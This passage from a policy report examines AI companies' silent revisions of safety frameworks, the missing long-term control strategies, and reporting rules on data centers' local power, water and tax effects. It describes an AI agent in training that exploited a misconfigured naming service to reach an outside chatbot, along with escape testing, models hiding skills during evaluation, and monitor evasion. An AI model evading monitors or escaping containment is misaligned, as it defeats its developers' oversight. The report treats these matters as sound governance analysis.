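| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

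xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves them out of the rate, which arguably makes the industry look better. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as unidentified would raise the strict figure to 71%. Half of those changes came in June 2026, after California began requiring a published justification for material changes.

Long explanations of revisions did little to prevent omissions. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its framework, including its reasons for giving up its promise to pause development unilaterally. But it did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit fewer changes, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

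Redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit, worked best. Anthropic has published them for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu checked one redline in full and found that it showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unannounced or only partly announced.

#### Mostly weaker, and less visibly so

When companies changed an existing commitment, they usually loosened it. Of 306 such changes across all twelve revisions, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by AI progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate. In a revision that it said "sharpened" its definitions, it replaced this with progress faster than "historical rates".

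The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not mean that the frameworks as a whole lost three promises for every one they gained. Weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up about 48% of all material changes when the new ones are included. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

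Companies were less open about the promises they weakened than about those they strengthened. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears (33% against 30%). Companies therefore seem to mention the subject of a weakened promise about as often as that of a strengthened one, but are less likely to make clear how the promise changed. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

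#### How far to trust the numbers

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest. Later checks also used Claude models, so no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

The models' codings matched Zhu's well on which changes were material. They matched less well on whether a company had announced a change, and in a sample of fifty cases agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced. The lenient rate is especially sensitive to judgment. It was 53% in an earlier round of coding, before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

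The result also depends on the unit of counting. The strict rate is 49% if announcing one change in a section counts as announcing the whole section. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but most changes were unannounced on the strict reading in every coding of the full set, and readers can check the quoted examples against the published frameworks. Zhu did not compare AI companies with other industries, so the study can't show whether they are unusually bad at explaining revisions.

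### Which failures the laws address

Current laws mainly address omissions. SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to summarize the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, which most companies in the transparency index did not disclose, and to state whether outside evaluators took part. But the required summaries do not close the gap in the index on repeatable tests, and the state laws do not address its gaps on energy and water.

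California's rules do little to prevent vagueness, since a company can still describe its thresholds with a phrase like "meaningful uplift". The rule against false statements is little help because a vague enough statement is hard to prove false. New York's requirement of detail and the European code's defined risk tiers should do more.

The laws only partly address changes. California's 30-day rule calls for a justification, and the European code calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a company to list every change, so a company could probably comply with a general description of the kind Zhu counts as a partial announcement. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had, but the rate did not improve.

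Unannounced changes also weaken the duty to follow a framework. An auditor or official who checks a company against the current text will hold it only to the loosened promise, and may never learn that the company once promised more.

Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment and state whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would take little work, because the company already has both versions. Zhu would accept a redline as compliance, which seems too generous. In the redline that Zhu checked, readers could see all five changes, but Anthropic did not say whether two of them made its commitments stronger or weaker. A redline with a short list of material changes would be better. European regulators need not wait for a new rule, because the AI Office already receives each update from the companies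 that signed the code and could calculate their silent revision rates itself.

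## What would a report on long-term safety strategy contain?

A report on long-term safety strategy would explain how a company expects to control systems much more capable than today's, including systems that do most of its research or produce work that its staff can no longer check. A company could publish a complete safety framework and announce every change to it without explaining this. The state laws cover defined catastrophic risks in a company's models. Their rule on internal use and the European code's forecasts of risk tiers touch on longer-term control, but neither requires a company to explain what it will do if its present methods of control stop working.

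OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with these laws, and it closely follows their definitions. The framework's risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has released, and in some cases to internal use where a model might get around oversight. The company's ambitions go well beyond these uses. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), writes that AI agents can already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, and that OpenAI aims to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision. A long-term strategy would explain how people can supervise AI researchers that work much faster than they do.

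### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One domain, "existential safety", covers preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. Seven outside experts graded evidence the institute had collected up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest existential safety grade, a D+. Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) failed. One written finding in the index gives the highest grade as C-, but the highest in the table of grades is D+.

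The domain has four indicators: a company's strategy, its monitoring of models used internally, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. For strategy, the institute asked whether companies had published credible plans in three areas:

- keeping very capable systems under control, including how to detect a system that pursues its own goals and how to respond to serious warning signs
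- managing the period when AI matches human ability in critical fields, with clear criteria for halting development and defenses against state-backed hackers
- governing such systems afterwards, including how to stop insiders from using them to seize political power and how to share the benefits if AI causes mass unemployment

The institute found no explicit public strategy for ensuring control at any of the nine companies, and none had published a numerical limit on the chance of losing control. The top three scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal strategy but has not published it. Outsiders cannot tell a company with a secret plan from one with no plan, but a disclosure duty would let them do so.

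These grades are judgments by reviewers who chose their own weights for the indicators. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute also campaigns on the issue, and one of its indicators in another domain is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The standard for existential safety is very high, since the institute wants plans that are "highly likely" to solve the core problems of control very soon. Nobody yet knows how to write such a plan, so the low grades partly reflect the state of the science.

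The absence of published strategies is stronger evidence than the grades, because readers can check it themselves. But the institute excluded documents that mainly advise governments and other outsiders, and companies have put some of their long-term thinking in those documents.

### What the leading companies have published

Anthropic has come closest to publishing a long-term plan with regular progress reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, includes sections on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals for reducing risk, which Anthropic treats as targets rather than firm commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company has promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must analyze the risks that remain after safeguards, set out plans for monitoring and reducing them, and disclose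 any goals the company missed.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two roadmap goals by launching several "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Neither achievement shows that its systems became safer, and outsiders cannot read the internal report. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the research projects, which should be more informative. It has also promised to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior. An auditor could test that promise by picking a sample of development work and checking whether the logs include it.

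Outside checks on these documents are limited. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review will not cover whether they worked. The company must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, has also been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers.

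OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, is mostly an account of current controls. The most detailed summary is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from a Japanese news outlet. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next:

- During research, the company trains models without internet access and monitors them, because it does not think it can yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm.
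- During internal deployment, staff use the model for real work with access to the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI relies more on alignment tests and monitoring at this stage.
- During external deployment, it adds investigations of misuse and, for its most capable models, tests by outsiders before release.

The document includes figures that an outsider with access could check. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but that doesn't include the time before someone gives the order. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured internet naming service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job.

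OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the research environment. This is a sensible test of today's defenses, but weak evidence that they would contain a much stronger model. A long-term plan would state the strongest model the company expects these defenses to contain and what will replace them after that.

Google DeepMind's safety team published a long technical plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in April 2025. The Future of Life Institute summarizes it as a research agenda for systems about as able as the top 1% of skilled adults. The plan concentrates on misuse and on misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Against misalignment, it proposes training the model to behave well and using security measures to limit the damage if training fails. The plan describes the technical problem more fully than a safety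 framework usually does, but as a safety team's research agenda, it does not commit the company to anything.

Google DeepMind's commitments are in its separate Frontier Safety Framework. The April 2026 version treats a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation as an early warning sign. If the company then judges the risk from important internal uses unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

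### Promises to pause, and why companies weakened them

The conditions under which a company would stop are perhaps the most important part of a long-term plan. The Future of Life Institute says four companies have weakened theirs.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures fall behind | Delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
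| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Halt development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold | First changed to "may" put on hold, then dropped |
| Meta | Stop development at its highest risk threshold | Develop with mitigations |

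OpenAI's change is the least clear-cut, because the company still promises to halt at one threshold. Anthropic's change is the sharpest. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that version with one that has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

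Anthropic's reason is that the level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones will soon be building the most advanced systems, which might make the world less safe. OpenAI similarly argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. OpenAI wants developers to adopt shared thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing them, but it has not proposed an exact threshold.

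The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, mostly accepts Anthropic's reasoning. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, though the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points seem right. A promise that a company will drop under pressure is misleading, but people who joined the company because of it cannot easily undo that choice.

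The new condition is also much harder to check. Under the 2023 promise, an outsider with access could compare Anthropic's safety procedures with what its policy required. Now the outcome depends on whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, which depends on its guesses about rivals' unreleased models. A company could make such a condition easier to check by publishing how it measures a lead and how large a lead counts as significant.

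OpenAI has slowed down without waiting for its rivals. In August 2026, it halted some training of its newest model for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the halt to a test in which its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and to signs that its upcoming Astra model was reaching the Critical threshold for hacking. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). After an incident in September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

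So a company that has weakened its pledge may still pause. But these two pauses in training lasted about two weeks or less, and they don't show what OpenAI would do if safety required it to give up its lead for a year.

### What a checkable plan would contain

A plan is checkable if an outsider with reasonable access could later determine whether the company did what it described. A checkable plan needs at least seven elements.

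| Element | What the company would state |
|---|---|
| Expected capabilities | What its systems will probably be able to do, by what date, and how confident it is |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the plan to work |
| Research milestones | Which safety results it needs, by when, and how it will test them |
| Resources | How many people work on safety and how much computing power they get |
| Conditions for slowing or stopping | What would trigger a pause and what would end it |
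| Decision-makers | Who can order a pause and who can overrule that person |
| Signs of failure | What evidence would make the company abandon the plan |

A company can easily leave out its assumptions because it may not notice that it is making them. OpenAI, for example, relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch. The company already tests how easily it can monitor its models. A long-term plan could set a minimum score on those tests and explain what the company will use instead of written reasoning if a model falls below it. Anthropic expects AI systems to do much of the research behind its own risk assessments. That plan assumes that these systems are not deceiving the company, and readers would want to know how Anthropic intends to check this.

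Milestones need a measurable result as well as a date. Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed by 2027 to have tools for examining a model's internal workings that could "reliably detect most model problems". Nobody can establish whether a tool does this, because nobody can count all of a model's problems. A better milestone would require one team to find at least 45 of 50 faults that another team had hidden in test models, without being told what to look for.

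Companies disclose little about the resources they give to safety work. In its evidence on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute names safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai but gives a headcount only for Z.ai's, which has ten or more technical staff. OpenAI has announced $7.5 million for a fund that supports independent alignment research. That sum is hard to interpret without knowing how much the company itself spends on safety and on making its models more capable. Figures on computing power may be even more informative than staff numbers, because a large safety team can do little if it has to wait for chips.

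The companies differ most clearly on who makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets company leaders reject an internal safety group's advice, but a board committee oversees their decisions and can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but the board and the trust must also approve if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its rivals are more dangerous. Meta gives the decision to its chief AI officer. Google DeepMind refers to the "appropriate governance function" without naming a final decision-maker, and xAI's framework does not define one either.

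### Rewriting a vague sentence

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says "We carefully balance capability development with proactive risk mitigation". Almost any conduct would fit this description. A company could claim a careful balance whether it used 1% or half of its computing power for safety.

A checkable version, with invented numbers, might read:

> In each quarter of 2027, we will use at least 15% of our research computing power for safety research, as defined in the appendix. If we miss this target, we will not start a training run larger than our largest so far until we have met it for a full quarter. Our head of safety research will publish the figure within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Only the board can grant an exception, and it must publish its reasons within a week.

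An auditor could check the percentage against the company's computing records, and anyone could see whether the figure came out on time. The definition in the appendix would be important because a company could relabel ordinary product testing as safety research. The company could also meet its target by running useless experiments. The rewritten sentence lets outsiders check whether the company kept its commitment, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

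### Safety cases as a form of strategy

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators and companies use them in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and feedback. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft will be hard, because new and complex behavior emerges as AI becomes more capable.

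A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe while our staff use it". Google DeepMind's technical plan describes two ways to support such a claim. In an inability case, the company argues that the model lacks the skills to do serious harm. This argument fails if the model hid its skills during testing. In a control case, the company argues that it would catch the model in time even if the model tried to do serious harm. That argument fails if the model can do the damage before anyone stops it.

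OpenAI's September incident shows why the second assumption matters. To make a control case based on its monitors, OpenAI would have to argue that the model could not do serious harm in the two and a half hours before the job stopped. A Future of Life Institute reviewer made a related objection to safety plans based on examining a model's internal workings, arguing that "detection is not prevention".

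Most safety cases concern a system that already exists. A company could turn one into a long-term strategy by writing the argument for a future system and marking the evidence it does not yet have. As models become more capable, inability cases will stop working. A company that expects this within two years could publish an outline of the control case it intends to use next. If it cannot yet show that its monitors would catch a model that understood how they worked, it would say so in the outline and make obtaining that evidence a research milestone.

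The company would still write its own argument and could choose flattering evidence. It would also have to withhold some details, since a full description of its monitors could help attackers or the models themselves evade them. It could publish its claims and assumptions and give the test details to a regulator or auditor.

### Are long-range plans just guesswork?

Companies can fairly object that nobody can plan AI research years ahead. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, announced in December 2025 that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer them completely and towards more practical methods. If a law treated such a change as a broken promise, companies would avoid publishing specific plans or keep following bad ones.

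Companies that are candid about their safety plans already face criticism that silent companies avoid. Anthropic, for example, received harsh criticism for dropping its promise to pause, which a company that never made such a promise would not have faced. A disclosure duty that applied to every large frontier developer would reduce this unfairness, because none of them could avoid criticism by staying silent. But companies could still protect themselves with vague forecasts unless the law required the seven elements above.

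Protecting honest forecasts that turn out to be wrong would also help. US securities law already does this for listed companies. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win damages over a forecast if the company labeled it as one and named the important factors that could make it wrong. A similar rule for AI safety plans could protect a forecast if the company stated its assumptions, believed them at the time, and promptly disclosed when they failed. SB 53 is a useful starting point because its ban on misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

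The objection applies most to predictions of what AI will be able to do in five years, and much less to the rest of the plan. A company knows how many safety researchers it employs, how much computing power they use and who can order a pause. It can also set its conditions for stopping without predicting when it will meet them. Legal protection for forecasts should not cover false statements about these matters.

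The law would also need to keep forecasts and commitments apart, because SB 53 requires a company to comply with everything in its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI already write separate documents for legal compliance, which lets them discuss long-term goals elsewhere with less legal risk. But a promise to pause that appears only in a voluntary document may not be enforceable under SB 53. It would be better to put forecasts and research goals in a protected strategy report, and the conditions for stopping in the framework that the company must follow.

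## What would a report on local effects contain?

A report on local effects would describe what one named site takes from the surrounding area and what it contributes. Most of the numbers come from meters, invoices and payrolls, so they are easier to define than the milestones in a long-term safety plan.

### Power and water at an example site

Reporting rules often use two ratios, power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE). PUE is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site where all the energy reached the computers would have a PUE of 1.0, and a site where half did would have a PUE of 2.0. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), computing equipment accounts for roughly half or more of a data center's power demand, and cooling for much of the rest. WUE is the litres of water a site consumes per kilowatt-hour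 of computing energy.

Anyone who knows the computing energy can turn these ratios into totals:

Total electricity = computing energy × PUE

Total water = computing energy × WUE

Suppose a site's computers draw 100 megawatts (MW) all year. A year has 8,760 hours, so they use 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). At a PUE of 1.2, the whole site uses about 1.05 million MWh, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. At a WUE of 1.0, it consumes 876 million litres of water, or about 231 million gallons.

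The ratios help engineers compare cooling systems, but the effects on residents depend on total water and power use. If the company triples its computing load to 300 MW and installs better cooling that halves its WUE to 0.5, the site will consume 1,314 million litres a year, 50% more than before. The company could still truthfully announce that it had halved its WUE. Margaret Cook of the Houston Advanced Research Center makes the same point about very large sites in *States push to end secrecy over data center water use* (Willson, 2025). PUE can also improve while power use grows. If it fell from 1.2 to 1.1 during the same expansion, the site's average draw would still rise from 120 MW to 330 MW.

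A company can also improve one ratio while worsening the other, because cooling a building by evaporating water often uses less electricity. Neither ratio measures whether the computers do useful work. Idle servers count as computing equipment, so switching them off can worsen a site's PUE even though the site uses less electricity.

Definitions also need care. According to Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026), an early version of California's reporting bill defined WUE as total water divided by the water used by the computing equipment. Nobody could have compared that figure with the litres per kilowatt-hour that companies elsewhere report. A law can avoid this mistake by citing the international standards for both ratios.

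### Peaks, seasons and sources

Annual totals leave out timing, which often determines how much strain a site causes. Utilities build enough power plants and lines to meet demand in the few hours when it is highest. The example site draws 120 MW on average but might draw 135 MW on a hot afternoon, when households are also running their air conditioners. If it cut its draw to 90 MW for those hours, the utility would need less new equipment, although the site's annual total would barely change. Climate XChange's *Transparency and Accountability* therefore recommends that data centers disclose how much their demand coincides with the grid's peaks and how flexible that demand is.

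Water demand has peaks too. The example site consumes 2.4 million litres on an average day. If half of its annual water evaporates between June and August, it averages about 4.8 million litres a day in summer, when rivers are low and farms need water most. A useful report would give monthly totals and the highest single-day total. Of the 17 state bills that Caltech compared in March 2026, only eight mentioned peak or maximum water use.

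The source of the water matters as much as the quantity. Using a litre of recycled wastewater strains a town's supply less than using a litre of treated drinking water, and pumping a litre from a shrinking aquifer may harm the next generation more than either. State records may not provide this information. In Louisiana, where Meta is building its largest data center, landowners do not need a permit to pump groundwater. Willson reports that a data center there has to register with the state only if it plans to pump more than 50,000 gallons a day.

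WUE also leaves out the water that power plants use to generate a site's electricity. The version of California's AB 2619 introduced in February 2026 would have counted this indirect use. That seems useful for state planning, but the power plant may be in another river basin, so a local report should list on-site and indirect water use separately.

### Effects on electricity bills

To calculate how much a data center adds to its neighbors' bills, someone has to estimate what the utility would have spent without the site. A local report can at least give the main inputs: the cost of equipment built for the site, the share the company will pay, and what the company owes if it leaves early or uses less power than it forecast.

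Suppose a utility spends $200 million on lines and a substation for a new site, and the company pays $150 million. If the utility recovers the remaining $50 million from its 250,000 other customers, each pays $200, plus financing costs. The company may also buy enough electricity to help pay for equipment the utility already owned, which would lower other customers' bills. A fair report would include both effects.

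Some states now regulate the cost instead of requiring a company to publish it. NCEL (2026), a caucus of state legislators who work on environmental policy, lists a South Dakota law that requires data centers to cover the costs they cause even if the company cancels the project. Under the *GRID Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, the energy secretary would study each existing grid-connected data center, including who pays for its connection and how much it adds to peak demand, before deciding whether to certify that it has no effect on rates. An official study would probably be more credible than a company's own estimate, but it would depend on the same assumptions about what would have happened without the site.

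### Air, noise and land

Many data centers have diesel generators for power cuts, and some run gas turbines every day because the grid cannot supply enough electricity. The amount of fuel a site burns is the easiest thing to report, and it gives a good estimate of carbon dioxide emissions. It is a poor guide to the pollutants that harm people nearby, because an engine with modern exhaust controls can emit about a tenth as much nitrogen oxide as an older one. Residents therefore also need to know the type of engine and the dates and hours it ran.

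Backup generators may run most when it is hardest for people to avoid the exhaust. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1010* (2026) requires utilities to develop a procedure for grid emergencies under which large customers must either reduce their demand or switch on their backup generators. Those customers must tell the utility about their generators but do not have to mention them in their annual report to the state.

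A report on noise needs to state where and when someone measured it. California's new law requires developers to estimate the average and maximum sound level at the loudest point on the property boundary, in A-weighted decibels, a scale adjusted for human hearing. Virginia instead requires developers to study the sound at homes and schools within 500 feet. The boundary figure is easier to check later, while the Virginia study is closer to what people will hear. Both approaches can understate the effect of cooling fans, because their low hum scores lower in A-weighted decibels than a higher-pitched sound of equal strength, yet it carries well and can keep people awake.

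Land use is simple to measure, but a report can easily understate it. Nebraska and California require disclosure of the data center's size in square feet, but a building's floor area omits the substation, the new power lines and any farmland the company has bought for later phases. A report should give the size of the whole site in acres, the site's previous use, and the area of any land the company has an option to buy.

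### Tax breaks and jobs

A company that publishes only the taxes it pays will look more generous than it is. Virginia, for example, taxes data centers $0.011 per kilowatt-hour from July 1, 2026, but still exempts qualifying equipment from sales tax, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). The example site would pay about $11.6 million a year at the full rate. If it also bought $2 billion of exempt computers, a 5% sales tax on them would have raised $100 million, or almost nine years of the electricity tax. Residents need to know both amounts and which government gains or loses the money, since a state tax does not necessarily pay for a county's roads.

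Job figures can mislead in a similar way because construction employs many people for a short time. Suppose a site receives $60 million in tax breaks, employs 1,500 people for two years of construction, and then has 50 permanent staff. The public cost is about $39,000 per job if the company counts both groups together, but $1.2 million per permanent job. A report should list the two groups separately, include contractors such as security guards, and count jobs as full-time equivalents.

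Few reporting rules cover jobs. The main exception is a bill, the New York State Assembly's *New York state sustainable data centers act* (2025), or A 9086. It would require developers to forecast how many full-time and part-time staff they will have and what percentage will live locally, then report the actual numbers each year.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The rules differ most in who can see the figures for a named site. In the table, "MW" means a site's electricity demand or capacity, except in the European Union (EU), where the threshold covers only computing equipment.

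| Rule | Status | Smallest site covered | When companies report | Main contents | Who receives a site's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska LB 1010 | Enacted | 10 MW | Every year by September 30 | Electricity, water, tax exemptions, incentives | A state department and a legislative committee |
| Virginia SB 94 | Enacted | 100 MW | Once, before zoning approval | Noise, plus water and land if the locality asks | The locality |
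| California AB 1577 | Enacted | 10 MW | Every year, with monthly figures; estimates with a permit application | Electricity, peak load, PUE, generator fuel; noise in the estimates | The state energy commission; local agencies get the estimates |
| New York A 9086 | Not enacted | 20 MW | Before construction, then every year | Energy, water, emissions, waste heat, jobs | Everyone, online |
| Federal S. 4213 | Not enacted | 25 MW | Every year, with monthly figures | Electricity, water and its source, PUE, WUE, forecasts | State or federal agencies; local governments on request |
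| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | In force | 0.5 MW | Every year by May 15 | Energy, PUE, water, WUE, waste heat, renewable power | National authorities and the European Commission |

Of the reports required by enacted American laws, Nebraska's is the most useful for judging a single site, because it names the owners and covers power, water and public subsidies in one document. According to Baird Holm's *Nebraska Legislature Approves Bills Regulating Energy Storage Resources, Data Centers* (2026), the law was set to take effect on July 17, 2026, which made the first reports due on September 30. The report's figures are annual, so they can't show a summer peak. The section that creates the report doesn't require it to be published and sets no penalty. It does require utilities to publish the annual energy use of every cryptocurrency mine they serve, but has no equivalent requirement for data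 centers.

Virginia's SB 94 is a planning rule. The Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) requires a noise study before a locality approves a new site of at least 100 MW, and lets the locality demand studies of water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forests. Nobody has to report afterwards whether the forecast was right. Smaller sites are exempt, as are expansions that add less than 100 MW to an approved site.

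The law still gives local officials some protection against lawsuits that they lacked before. State delegate Josh Thomas, whose similar bill the previous governor vetoed in 2025, told Willson that developers can sue a locality for acting arbitrarily. If state law lists the questions, officials can ask them with less fear of being sued.

#### California's missing water figures

Governor Newsom vetoed a water reporting bill in 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) quotes him as reluctant to impose "rigid reporting requirements about operational details" before he understood the effect on businesses. He signed AB 1577 on September 21, 2026, after legislators had removed much of the original version.

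As introduced, AB 1577 covered sites with as little as 0.5 MW of computing capacity and required monthly reports, including total water, drinking water and water usage effectiveness. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026) reproduces, starts at 10 MW and requires reports at least once a year. It does not require water figures, although some summaries still mention them. Operators must still normally break down their energy use, peak load, power usage effectiveness and generator fuel by month, so officials can spot a site that strains the grid every August.

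Residents will not see how much energy a particular data center uses, because the energy commission may publish only anonymized totals. A statewide total could fall while one town's data center doubled its demand. The permit estimates go to the city or county, but the law bars officials from revealing the energy use of a specific data center customer. That restriction doesn't mention noise, so a city could probably publish the sound estimates. Developers do not have to update those estimates with measurements once the site is running.

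#### New York's unfinished bills

A 9086 would give residents the most information. A developer would submit its forecasts at least 180 days before construction, regulators would post them online within ten days, and the developer would hold at least two public hearings. Each later report would compare the site's actual energy use with the original forecast, so a company that won approval with a low estimate would have to publish its error every year. But developers would have to forecast their water use only if they needed a state permit to withdraw the water. A site that buys water from the town might not have to forecast its use, though it would report its actual use later.

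The legislature instead passed a broader bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4, 2026. Its sponsor says it includes parts of the sustainable data centers bill (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill requires developers of sites of 20 MW or more to give residents 30 days' notice of a hearing, with detailed explanations of the expected power use, water use and tax incentives (New York State Senate, 2026). The state must also publish a single study of the whole industry within 18 months. *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (Best Law Firms, 2026) does not include an annual report on each site in its summary of developers' duties, so residents could lose the chance to compare forecasts with results.

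Governor Hochul separately issued an executive order on July 14 that temporarily paused some state environmental permits for the largest new data centers, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The bill had not yet reached her desk on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

#### The federal bill and the EU

Senator Richard Durbin's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, S. 4213, 2026) combines several of the best features of the state rules. Operators would report monthly power and water use, the source of the water, and forecasts for at least the next five years. Local governments could ask to see these reports, while the public would get regional totals. A company that negligently failed to report to federal agencies would owe $20,000 per day. The Senate sent the bill to committee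 on March 25, according to Legisletter's *S. 4213* (2026), and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

EU rules cover far smaller sites than any of the American rules. The EU directive requires operators to publish their information, except for trade secrets and other confidential material. That exception is broad, and the EU's central database shows the public only combined figures. A European resident may therefore learn no more about a nearby site than a Californian does, even though European officials hold data on many more sites.

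A company could also avoid a rule with a 10 MW threshold by building three neighboring 9 MW data centers. The New York bill closes this loophole by counting connected sites under common control as one data center. California's definition refers to a "facility, or part of a facility" and does not clearly count such sites together.

### Nondisclosure agreements

If companies must report only once a site opens, residents learn too late to influence whether it gets built. Nondisclosure agreements keep residents uninformed during the negotiations and can limit what they learn years later. According to a report Willson cites from the American Water Works Association, which represents water utilities, some agreements bar utilities from disclosing how much water data centers use.

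Companies give three main reasons for secrecy besides protecting their negotiations over land. They argue that rivals could infer a data center's design from its water use. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Willson that detailed information could make data centers targets for attack. It also objects that reporting rules single out one industry.

The design argument has some force for hourly or daily data, which might reveal how hard a company is running its computers, but it is much weaker for a monthly total published six months later. Security concerns justify withholding floor plans and the layout of backup systems, but an attacker would learn little from a town's annual water bill about a building already visible from the road. Legislators could answer the fairness objection by covering every large user of power or water. Virginia's law already defines a "high energy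 use facility" by its electricity demand alone.

Lawmakers in several states, including Wisconsin and Florida, have proposed banning or restricting these agreements between developers and local governments. Under a narrow ban, a developer could still sign an agreement with a state agency or a utility, or have a partner sign one, as with OpenAI's Wisconsin project. A ban would also allow officials to speak without requiring them to, and they may prefer to stay quiet until they have made a deal.

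A better rule would list the facts that must be public before any vote, such as the owner's name, peak power, highest daily water use and tax breaks. It would also make any contract to hide those facts unenforceable. Companies could still keep their land prices and engineering designs secret. New York's hearing notice follows part of this approach, but residents might get only 30 days to study the figures, and officials may have committed themselves politically by then.

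### Layoffs where companies use AI

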